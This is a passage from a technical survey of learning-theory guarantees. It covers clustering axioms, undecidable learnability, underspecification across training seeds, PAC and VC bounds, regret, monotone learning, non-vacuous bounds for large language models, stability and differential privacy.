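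Richness requires that some distances make the function put each of three towns, A, B and C, in its own cluster. Suppose these are 3 km for AB, 4 km for AC and 5 km for BC. Richness also requires that other distances make it put all three towns in one cluster. Suppose these are 1, 2 and 2 km, in the same order. Multiplying them by 5 gives 5, 10 and 10 km, and scale invariance requires the towns to remain in one cluster. But each of these distances is larger than the corresponding distance in the first case, where every distance was between clusters, so consistency requires the function to keep the towns apart. These two requirements contradict each other. The same argument works for any larger number of points.

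Any two of the requirements are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters with the smallest gap between them. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it is scale-invariant and consistent but not rich. If it stops when all gaps exceed 10 km, it is rich and consistent but not scale-invariant, because doubling every distance can change the result. If it stops when all gaps exceed a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it is scale-invariant and rich but not consistent.

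Most critics blame consistency. *Clustering Redemption* (2018) points to cases where shrinking the distances inside one cluster splits it into two obvious subclusters. For example, eight towns spread along a valley might form one cluster, far from another on the coast. Suppose the four northern towns are moved close together, and the four southern towns too, without increasing the distance between any two towns in the valley. Consistency requires the valley to remain one cluster, though most people would now see two. Kleinberg also considered a weaker requirement, under which such a change may split or merge clusters. According to *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024), he stated that some methods satisfy this requirement along with richness and scale invariance.

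In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ben-David and Ackerman (2008) argue that the impossibility is largely an artefact of Kleinberg's formalism. They set requirements for a quality measure, a function that takes the points and a partition and scores how strong the clustering is. Consistency then requires only that a partition's score not fall when its clusters become tighter and move further apart. In the valley, the old partition scores at least as high as before, but the partition with separate northern and southern clusters can then score higher. They give several natural measures that satisfy all their requirements.

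Kleinberg's theorem still applies to any function that uses such a measure to choose a partition. If the function always returns the highest-quality partition, and there are no ties, it is scale-invariant and rich, so it can't be consistent in his sense. The conflict therefore remains, but the reply shows that people can give up Kleinberg's version of consistency and keep most of the intuition behind it.

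Changing the type of output also helps. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) proves that versions of the three requirements are compatible for methods that return a hierarchy of nested clusters. A hierarchy can contain both the whole valley and its northern and southern halves, so the method does not have to choose between them.

Requirements on a single model can conflict too. If a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect risk score cannot in general be calibrated in both groups and also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across them. The danger is greater for learners, because when nobody knows the right output, a specification may only be able to constrain how outputs relate to each other. Scale invariance and consistency are both constraints of this kind. Each looks harmless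 for a single pair of datasets, and the contradiction appears only across a chain of several.

### Whether a class is learnable can be undecidable

Before requiring a learner to succeed on some class of problems, we would like to know whether any learner can. *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether any learner can succeed.

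The motivating example is advertising. A website wants to choose a set of people that is likely to include its future visitors, but knows only a sample of past visitors. In the mathematical version, people are points between 0 and 1, and the unknown distribution P gives all its probability to finitely many of them. The learner must return a finite set that contains, say, at least 90% of the probability. Returning the sample is not enough, because P may be spread evenly over a million points.

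If the points were whole numbers, a variant of the threshold learner would work by returning every whole number from 0 up to the largest in the sample. This set is finite, and with enough records it probably misses little of the probability. The same method fails for points between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below the largest one in the sample.

Whether some cleverer method works depends on how many sizes of infinite set there are. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, one can arrange the points between 0 and 1 in an order, different from the usual one, in which the points before any given point x can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner can then proceed as follows:

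1. Find the sample point x that comes last in this order.
2. Among the other sample points, find the one with the highest number on x's list, and call it y.
3. Return x and every point on x's list up to y.

The two points x and y determine the returned set, which is finite and contains the whole sample. If a pair of sample points determines a set with less than 90% of the probability, the other n − 2 sample points all fall inside that set with probability at most 0.9ⁿ⁻². Summing this bound over the n(n − 1) ordered pairs shows that, with 150 records, the learner returns such a set with probability below 0.4%.

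If there are instead infinitely many sizes of infinite sets between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learner succeeds. Gödel and Cohen had shown that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, and they are also compatible with infinitely many sizes in between. So nobody can prove from these axioms whether this problem is learnable.

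The setting is very unusual. Ben-David and colleagues trace the difficulty to their definition of a learner as any function from samples to sets, whether or not a program could compute it. Nobody can write down the order that the method above uses. The problem disappears on a computer, which can store only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, because a learner is allowed to return all of them. For ordinary classification with two labels, a combinatorial quantity called the VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable, whether or not the continuum hypothesis holds. The result is a reason not to assume that such a criterion always exists, but it gives engineers little reason to worry.

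Results for computable learners are more encouraging. In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues ask whether adding one record to a dataset could change the label that the resulting model gives to a point x. For example, the threshold learner set its cut-off at 0.52 on the earlier five records. An extra record can raise the cut-off but never lower it, so every point up to 0.52 keeps its positive label, while a positive record at 0.80 would change the label of 0.55. Crook and colleagues prove that a procedure can answer this question for every computable learner, under mild conditions on the inputs, though it may give no answer when the model leaves x unclassified. They make no claim about how long the procedure takes and don't intend anyone to implement it.

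### Training leaves behaviour open

Many neural networks can reach the same low error on data like the training data and still differ in other ways, just as several cut-offs fitted the five records equally well.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies used the same training data but different random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences was between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

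*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.6 per day and D is 2.5 days, so both settings fit early case counts equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first setting, and about 6% with the second.

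They found the same pattern in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different seeds. On the usual test images, average accuracy was about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points, but average accuracy fell to about 20%, so the drop in accuracy shared by all 50 models was far larger than the differences between them. The sentence experiment is better evidence that the seed alone can determine whether a model acquires an ability.

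The learners arguably did what their designers asked, since the designers required a good test score and got one. Designers who also care about pixelated images or swapped sentences can add these to the requirement, provided they think of them in advance. A specification can then express the requirement as a property of the learner, such as "at least 95% of runs return a model that handles swapped sentences". But someone who has only one model and its test score cannot tell whether the learner satisfies it.

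More recent studies of language models suggest that the effect of the seed varies a lot between tasks. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes from scratch, with ten seeds for each size. Training was highly consistent across seeds, though a few runs were clear outliers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied tasks in which small models must handle longer sequences than they saw in training. Runs with different seeds could fall into two groups, one that learned the task and one that did not, so an average accuracy of 50% may not describe any of the models.

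### Large training runs are rarely repeated

Supporting a claim about most training runs by testing takes many runs. For example, 59 successes in a row would be reasonable evidence that at least 95% of runs succeed, because that result would have a probability below 5% if the true success rate were lower.

Training a small model 59 times takes an afternoon. Meta reported using 30.84 million graphics-processor hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters. That is about 80 days on 16,000 processors, so 59 runs would take about 13 years. Directly testing how much each training record matters would require another run for every record. Checking a relational property requires at least two runs, but in practice developers of the largest models have only one full-scale run to examine.

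Developers usually get around this by testing the procedure on smaller models. The largest models in *PolyPythias* have 410 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1. To apply the results to the larger model, developers have to assume that variation between runs doesn't change much with size, which is doubtful for some abilities. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs changes with scale. Developers can also repeat only the last part of a run from a saved state, but this doesn't show how the earlier part might have gone.

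Testing a learner requires repeated training runs, and their expense limits how much testing is feasible. Proofs do not require these runs, which is a reason to want theorems about learners where tests are least informative, provided that the theorems' assumptions hold for the procedure in use.

### The case that learners are easier

A learning algorithm is often a short piece of code in which people chose every step. The update rule of SGD fits on one line. The model that SGD returns may consist of billions of numbers that nobody chose, and nobody knows what each one means. In this respect, the learner is a more natural object for a proof than the model.

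Models are also hard to specify when the task has no exact definition, a problem that specifying the learner can partly avoid. Crook and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether a picture shows a cat. A cat is as hard to define exactly as an obstacle on the road. But a specification of the learner can require the returned model to be nearly as accurate as the best model in the class, on the distribution that supplied the training data. The labelled pictures are then used in place of a definition of a cat. This requirement is exact, although it inherits any mistakes in the labels.

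Some proofs about learners never look inside the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe one for a method called forward-validation, which chooses among m learners:

1. Split the n records into two halves, and train every learner on the first half.
2. Count each resulting model's errors on the second half.
3. Return the model with the fewest errors.

The average error of the returned model exceeds that of the best of the m learners by at most √(ln m / n). With 1,000 learners and 10,000 records, the difference is at most 2.6 percentage points. The learners can be neural networks of any size, because the proof requires only that the second half of the data was not used for training. Similarly, a proof that training is differentially private depends on the noise the procedure adds, not on what the network has learned.

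The bound for forward-validation guarantees only that the chosen learner is about as good as the best of the 1,000, which may itself be bad. It also does not cover how the returned model treats any particular picture. Learners are easier to reason about when the property depends on something the designers control, such as the noise or the split of the data, than when it concerns what the models do on particular inputs. In the second case, the proof must account for how every permitted dataset affects the whole of training.

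Van Wesel and Goodloe's memorandum describes an automatic gearbox with requirements of both types. Its controller learns when to change gear by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The requirements include that the controller never push the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute, and that learning converge. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose proving convergence mathematically for arbitrary data, though they warn that such guarantees may not work out in practice.

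The limit on engine speed is harder to guarantee, because the controller keeps learning while the car is in use. If the learning stopped, engineers could verify the controller like any other fixed program. But each update changes the controller, and the learner sometimes tries a random gear to explore. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore propose checking requirements on the controller's actions while it is running. Even with the convergence proof, the controller could choose a gear that damages the engine before its learning has converged.

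## Guarantees that the learner will predict well

A proof that learning converges, such as the one proposed for the gearbox, does not establish how good the model is after a given amount of data. Statistical learning theory addresses that question for prediction errors. Its central definition is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

### PAC learning and its agnostic version

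A hypothesis class F is PAC learnable if there are a learner A and a function g such that

for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, all distributions of inputs, all labelling rules f in F and all n ≥ g(ε, δ): Pr(error of A(D; r) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D consists of n independent inputs labelled by f, and the probability is over the draw of D and the random bits r. In the name, "approximately" refers to the permitted error ε and "probably" refers to the failure probability δ. Users choose ε and δ to suit their purpose. The function g must then give a sufficient number of records without any information about the distribution or f.

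This definition assumes that some model in F is perfect. Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption. The distribution P now ranges over all distributions of pairs (x, y), so two patients with the same protein level may have different diagnoses. Since a low error may be impossible, the requirement becomes

Pr(error of A(D; r) ≤ L* + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where L* is the lowest error that models in F can achieve under P. The difference between a model's error and L* is its excess risk. The threshold learner does not meet this requirement, because without a true cut-off its error can stay far above L*.

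### How many records the threshold learner needs

If a true cut-off t exists, the threshold learner's error exceeds ε with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, whatever the distribution of protein levels. Tassarotti and colleagues give the following proof:

1. The returned cut-off never exceeds t, so the model mislabels a point only if it lies above the returned cut-off and at or below t.
2. If the points at or below t have a total probability of at most ε, the error cannot exceed ε.
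3. Otherwise, let θ be the largest number such that the interval from θ to t, including both ends, has probability at least ε. The part of this interval strictly above θ then has probability at most ε.
4. If some training point falls in the interval, it is positive, so the returned cut-off is at least θ. All mislabelled points then lie strictly above θ, and the error is at most ε.
5. Each training point misses the interval with probability at most 1 − ε, so all n independent points miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

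For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the number of records n must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is 59, since the left side is 0.051 with 58 records and 0.048 with 59. Higher confidence takes few additional records, as 135 are enough for 99.9% confidence in the same error. Greater accuracy takes more, as an error of at most 0.5% with 95% confidence requires 598.

Two standard textbooks prove a version of this result with a mistake in step 3. They choose a θ for which the interval has probability exactly ε, but such a θ may not exist. Suppose a blood test gives only the readings 0 and 1, each for half of all patients, and that t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. An interval that ends at 0.5 has probability 0.5 if it contains 0 and probability zero if it doesn't, so its probability is never 0.25. The textbook proof therefore covers only some distributions, while the definition of PAC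 learning requires all of them. The theorem is true, but Tassarotti and colleagues found that justifying the corrected step was the hardest part of checking the proof by machine.

### VC dimension

The proof for cut-offs relies on a convenient interval, and most hypothesis classes have no such interval. A more general method measures how flexible a class is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them positive or negative, some model in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

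The class of cut-offs shatters the point 0.5, because a cut-off of 0.6 labels it positive and a cut-off of 0.4 labels it negative. It shatters no pair, because no cut-off labels the smaller point negative and the larger one positive. The VC dimension of the class is therefore 1. If the models are instead intervals, with positive labels inside and negative labels outside, the dimension is 2. Intervals can label any two points in all four ways, but no interval can label the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative.

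For classification with two labels, a hypothesis class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, apart from technical conditions on infinite classes. The same is true of agnostic PAC learning.

One half of the theorem follows from the no-free-lunch argument. If the dimension is infinite, then for every n the class shatters some set of 2n points. By that argument, the learner often fails on some labelling of those points, even though the class contains a model that fits that labelling perfectly. So no number of records is enough for all distributions.

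The other half depends on counting labellings. A class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)ᵈ ways if n is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. When n is much larger than d, this is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible labellings. Cut-offs, for instance, can label 1,000 different points in only 1,001 ways. The proof adds a hypothetical second dataset of the same size and compares each model's error rates on the two. These error rates depend only on how the model labels the 2n points, so the proof can treat an infinite class almost like a finite one. For any single labelling, the probability that the two error rates differ by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with n. The number of labellings grows only as a power of n, so with enough records the training error is very likely to be close to the true error for every model at once.

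The VC dimension also determines how fast the error falls. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, give the best possible excess risk, apart from constant factors and a term for the confidence level, as

√(L*d / n) + d/n

With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this is 0.01% if the class contains a perfect model and 0.11% if the best model has an error of 1%. A bound that ignores L* is of order √(d/n), which is 1% in both cases. Learners that must return a model from F, including empirical risk minimisation, cannot always reach the better rate. With more than two labels, a different quantity, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, determines which classes are learnable.

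### Bounds for every model and bounds for one learner

The VC argument never uses the learner. It limits the uniform deviation, which is the largest difference between training error and true error over all models in the class. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, derive such a bound from a measure of how well a class can fit noise. Toss a coin for each training record to give it the sign +1 or −1. For each model, multiply its loss on each record by that record's sign, take the average, and ignore whether the average is positive or negative. The Rademacher complexity R is the largest such value over all models, averaged over the coin tosses and datasets. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

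uniform deviation ≤ 2R + √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

Because the bound holds for every model in the class at once, an engineer can try any number of them on the same data and keep whichever she likes. The drawback is that the bound must also cover models the learner would never return.

Facts about the algorithm can improve a guarantee considerably, but each proof that uses them must be redone when the algorithm changes. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the threshold learner needs 59 records, and the proof relies on its cut-off never exceeding t. A learner that may return any cut-off consistent with the training labels can err on either side of t. Applying the same argument to an interval on each side gives a failure probability of at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ, so 72 records suffice. If the training error must be within 5 percentage points of the true error for every cut-off, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz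 inequality, applied on each side of t, gives 877 records.

### Regret

A spam filter faces senders who change their messages to get past it, so its next message is not an independent draw from a fixed distribution. A guarantee for this setting can compare the learner with N fixed predictors, called experts. In each of T rounds, the learner follows one expert, and then learns the loss of every expert in that round, a number between 0 and 1. Its regret is

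regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best single expert

The best expert is the one with the lowest total loss over all T rounds, which nobody knows until the end.

Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, gives every expert a weight of 1 at the start. In each round it follows an expert at random, with probability proportional to the weights. It then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η·loss), where η is a positive number fixed in advance. For every sequence of losses,

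expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The proof follows the logarithm of the total weight, which starts at ln N. In each round it falls by at least η times Hedge's expected loss, minus η²/8. It cannot fall below the logarithm of the best expert's weight, which is −η times that expert's total loss. Together, these two facts give the bound, which is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2).

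Suppose the experts are the 101 cut-offs 0, 0.01, …, 1, and Hedge diagnoses 1,000 patients in turn, learning the true diagnosis after each. Then η is about 0.19, so a wrong diagnosis reduces a cut-off's weight by about 17%. In expectation, Hedge makes at most √(1,000 × 4.615 / 2), or about 48, more mistakes than the best cut-off. This bound holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm selects the patients, as long as the opponent can't foresee Hedge's random choices. But if the best cut-off misdiagnoses 400 patients, Hedge may misdiagnose 448 and still satisfy the guarantee.

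If every cut-off between 0 and 1 is an expert, N is infinite and low regret is impossible, although the VC dimension is only 1. For example, the threshold learner might see the positive points 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, each halfway between the last point and 1. Each point lies above all the earlier ones, so the learner labels it negative, while a cut-off of 1 makes no mistakes. Against any other learner, an opponent can pick each new point between the largest positive and the smallest negative so far, and toss a coin for its label. The learner is wrong half the time on average, yet some cut-off fits all the labels. Independent draws from one distribution are very unlikely to produce such a sequence, which is why the same class is easy to learn in the PAC sense.

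Low regret can also help when records do come from one source. The annotated reading list *Low-Regret Learning* summarises a theorem by Agarwal and Duchi on this point.

*Low-Regret Learning* (2012) states that a learner with low regret predicts new data almost as well as the best expert if records far apart in the sequence are nearly independent.

### Monotone learning

PAC bounds shrink as the dataset grows, but the actual error can rise while remaining below the bound. A learner is monotone if, for every distribution and every n, its expected error with n + 1 records is no higher than with n. In *Open Problem*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked to what extent learners that minimise training loss are monotone.

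The threshold learner is monotone if the labels follow a true cut-off, t. An extra record never moves the learned cut-off away from t, so the error can't rise on any dataset, which is more than the definition requires. Without a true cut-off, the learner may not be monotone. If protein levels are uniform and patients have the disease only when their level is between 0.40 and 0.60, the learner's expected error is 20% with no records, 26% with one and 31% with two.

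More surprisingly, ordinary least-squares regression can also predict worse with more data, even when performance is measured by the squared loss that it minimises. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, fit the one-parameter model θx to data in which y is always 1. Almost all records have x = 0.1, but one in 100,000 has x = 1. From a single record, the learner nearly always gets θ = 10, which fits the common records perfectly, and its expected loss is about 0.00082. With 99 records, the expected loss is about 0.00101, or 24% higher. The larger dataset is more likely to contain a rare record, and one such record among 99 pulls θ down to 5.5 because its input is ten times as large. The expected loss falls again only with many more records.

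Loog and colleagues prove that for every dataset size n, there is a distribution for which one more record increases the expected loss of least squares. The same is true of linear models with two other standard losses. In one of their experiments, penalising large parameters made a monotone learner non-monotone. But estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance is monotone whenever the data are bounded.

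Monotonicity and PAC learnability are independent. A learner that memorises its records and gives a default label to every input it hasn't seen is monotone. But it cannot learn in the PAC sense when inputs are continuous, since new inputs almost never match old ones.

One way to repair a learner is to replace the current model only when a statistical test on held-out data shows that the new one is significantly better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019), also by Viering, Mey and Loog, proves that this gives a monotone learning curve with high probability. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), the repaired learner may learn more slowly in practice.

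In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) removed the qualification "with high probability" for classification by converting any learner A into a learner M that is monotone for every distribution. M's expected error with n records exceeds A's expected error with some number of records between n/30 − 1 and n by at most a term of order √(ln n / n). With 30,000 records, M might therefore do little better than A does with 1,000.

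Choosing the model with the fewest errors on held-out data is not enough, because by bad luck the choice may fall on a worse model. Bousquet and colleagues make room for such accidents by deliberately worsening the models at first:

1. Train A on the first part of the data to get a model, and on a longer part to get a candidate to replace it.
2. For each model, use further records to choose between the model and its exact opposite, which keeps the expected error at or below one half.
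3. Change some of the resulting labels at random. Since the expected error is at most one half, this noise cannot reduce it.
4. Use less noise as the dataset grows, and switch to the candidate only if it does sufficiently better on held-out records.

Reducing the noise lowers the expected error more than an occasional bad switch raises it. Every PAC-learnable class therefore has a monotone agnostic PAC learner. The theorem is about the share of wrong labels, so it doesn't cover the squared loss in the regression example.

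### Deep networks

Large neural networks often predict well on new data, but classical bounds on their error are usually vacuous, meaning no better than a trivial limit such as 100% error. In 2016 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted them perfectly. If a class of models can fit any labels on its training inputs, some model in it has a loss of 1 on exactly the records with the sign +1, and another has a loss of 1 on exactly those with the sign −1. One of these groups contains at least half the records, so R is at least 1/2 and the bound's 2R term alone is at least 1.

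Keeping the network fixed and searching only for a good prompt doesn't necessarily help. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points to the enormous number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. For these prompts and 500 examples, the finite-class bound √(ln|F| / (2n)) is 1.04.

Compression bounds avoid giving every model in the class the same penalty. Before seeing the data, someone assigns each model h a prior probability π(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

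error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model h with a failure probability of δπ(h), where π(h) is the model's prior probability. These failure probabilities add up to at most δ. A common prior gives a model that compresses to C bits a probability of about 2^(−C). With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the error bound for a model that compresses to 1,000 bits is 19 percentage points above the model's training error. For a model that needs 100,000 bits, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

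PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to networks whose parameters are drawn at random for each prediction. Their penalty depends on how far training has moved the parameter distribution from the prior. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound of this kind in 2017, for a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits.

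*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. It counted each document as one record, because the tokens within a document are not independent. There are far fewer documents than parameters, so the method had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead and gave bounds for models with as many as 70 billion parameters. Its guarantee for LLaMA2 covers a version with each parameter rounded to 2 bits, not the original model.

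Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bounds by using the fact that a good model's loss varies less from token to token. They tested the theory on models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For a typical model they estimate that the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2 nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of two smaller models. In bits per token, the figures are:

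| Source and model | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, typical model | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The guarantee for GPT-2 Small is barely better than guessing, and with 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous. The guarantee from Finzi and colleagues is much stronger but narrower. It bounds the expected loss if each next token were drawn afresh after the same preceding text as in training, so it does not cover new documents.

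Guaranteed performance comes closest to measured performance in fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the original model as fixed, so they only have to compress the change to its parameters. They first train a version with many adjustable parameters by rewarding correct answers. They then train a second version, with very few adjustable parameters, to imitate the first, and round those parameters. The result retains 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning.

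Their bound on accuracy depends on the number of training prompts m, the number of sampled answers per prompt k, and the compressed size C of the change in bits:

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

For example, with 10,000 prompts, 100 answers to each, a change of 100 bits and 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is 7 percentage points below the measured accuracy. In four domains, including mathematics and programming, Zhu and colleagues report guaranteed accuracies within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy and 9–51% above the original models' accuracy.

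For the threshold learner, we know that 59 records suffice before anyone collects them, whereas a compression bound can be computed only after training and may turn out to be useless. A compression bound also does not depend on how the learner found the model, so Zhu and colleagues could search with a large model even though the bound counted only the small change at the end. To certify one finished model, a separate test set is usually better. With 10,000 test records not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, however large the model. A bound from the training data is more useful when no records can be spared for testing, or to explain why large networks generalise at all.

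### What the bounds assume about future data

Every PAC-type bound assumes that future records come from the same distribution as the training records. Most also assume that the training records are independent. If the first assumption is false, more data cannot make up for it.

Suppose the threshold learner returns a threshold of 0.52 at a hospital where levels are uniform and t = 0.60, so the model's error is 8%. At a second hospital, which sees only borderline cases with levels between 0.53 and 0.60, the model is wrong about every patient. Limiting how much the distribution of levels can differ between the hospitals would restore a weaker guarantee. If no range of levels is more than three times as common at the second hospital as at the first, the error there is at most 24%. But this limit is a further assumption about the second hospital, and the training records from the first provide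 no evidence for it.

A property that holds for every model a learner returns can still hold at the second hospital. The threshold learner's cut-off is at most t for any distribution of protein levels, so its model still labels no healthy patient positive there if t is the same at both hospitals.

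## Guarantees that the output depends little on the particular data

A PAC guarantee allows two training runs on almost the same records to return very different models, provided that both predict well. A patient may want more than that, namely that the model would be much the same without her record. A research group may want colleagues with their own data to arrive at the same model. Both are relational requirements, and so is EASA's objective on the stability of learning algorithms, which leaves open which changes to the data count. Four definitions settle that question in different ways:

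| Guarantee | Data in the two runs | Random bits | What must be close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | any two datasets that differ in one record | averaged over | the expected loss on every record |
| Differential privacy | any two datasets that differ in one record | averaged over | the probability of every set of models |
| Replicability | two fresh datasets from one distribution | shared | the models, which must usually be identical |
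| Global stability | two fresh datasets from one distribution | separate | the models, which must be identical with some minimum probability |

### Uniform stability

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. A learner has uniform stability β, a notion that Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced in 2002, if

for all neighbouring D and D′ and all records z: |E ℓ(A(D; r); z) − E ℓ(A(D′; r); z)| ≤ β

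where E is the average over the random bits. Suppose a learner returns the average θ of n numbers between 0 and 1, with the loss (θ − y)². Replacing one number moves θ by at most 1/n and changes the loss on any y by at most 2/n, so β is at most 2/n.

According to *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023), early work on stability aimed to show that learners generalise, meaning that they do about as well on new data as in training. In the basic argument, D consists of n records drawn from P, z′ is one further record drawn from P, and Dᵢ is D with its i-th record, zᵢ, replaced by z′.

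1. The expected loss on new data is the average of ℓ(A(D; r); z′), because z′ played no part in training.
2. The expected training loss on record i is the average of ℓ(A(D; r); zᵢ). Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from P, swapping them changes no average, so this equals the average of ℓ(A(Dᵢ; r); z′).
3. D and Dᵢ are neighbouring, so these two averages differ by at most β. This holds for every i, so the expected training loss and the expected loss on new data also differ by at most β.

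The threshold learner has the worst possible value, β = 1. On the earlier five records it returns 0.52. Replacing 0.52 with another positive point, 0.20, makes the learner return 0.35 and raises the loss on a positive patient at 0.50 from 0 to 1. Yet the learner generalises well, because its training error is 0 and its expected error on new data is at most 1/(n + 1). So uniform stability is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. The proof requires the change in loss to be small only on average over datasets, but the definition requires it to be small for every pair.

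A simple way to reduce β is to train on a random subsample of the data. If the threshold learner trains on 100 records picked at random from 10,000, a replaced record has a 1% chance of being among them, so β is at most 0.01. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* that such subsampling gives every class of finite VC dimension a learner that is stable in a sense close to uniform stability.

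### Differential privacy

The subsampled learner still publishes one patient's exact protein level as its cut-off. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, excludes this by limiting how much one record can change the probability of any result. A learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

for all neighbouring D and D′ and all sets of models S: Pr(A(D; r) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′; r) ∈ S) + δ

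The probabilities are over the algorithm's random bits alone. The guarantee requires no assumptions about where the data come from, so it also covers datasets that no realistic distribution would produce.

Suppose δ = 0 and someone who knows every record but one thinks there is a 1% chance that the last one is Alice's. Seeing the trained model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. The probability can then rise to at most 2.7% if ε = 1, but to as much as 97% if ε = 8, so a guarantee with ε = 8 excludes very little by itself.

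The term δ allows for rare failures. It should be far below 1/n, because a program that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Subsampling fails for the same reason, as Kalavasis and colleagues note. In the example with 10,000 patients, it gives δ = 0.01, which is a hundred times 1/n.

Under this definition, nothing computed from a private model can weaken the guarantee unless the computation uses the data again. For a group of k records, the guarantee holds with kε in place of ε and a larger δ. Privacy also implies uniform stability. For losses between 0 and 1, β is at most e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.105 when ε = 0.1 and δ is tiny.

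The threshold learner is not private for any ε when δ is below 1. It returns 0.52 with probability 1 if the dataset contains the point 0.52 and with probability 0 if that point is removed, so the inequality would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, that is, δ ≥ 1.

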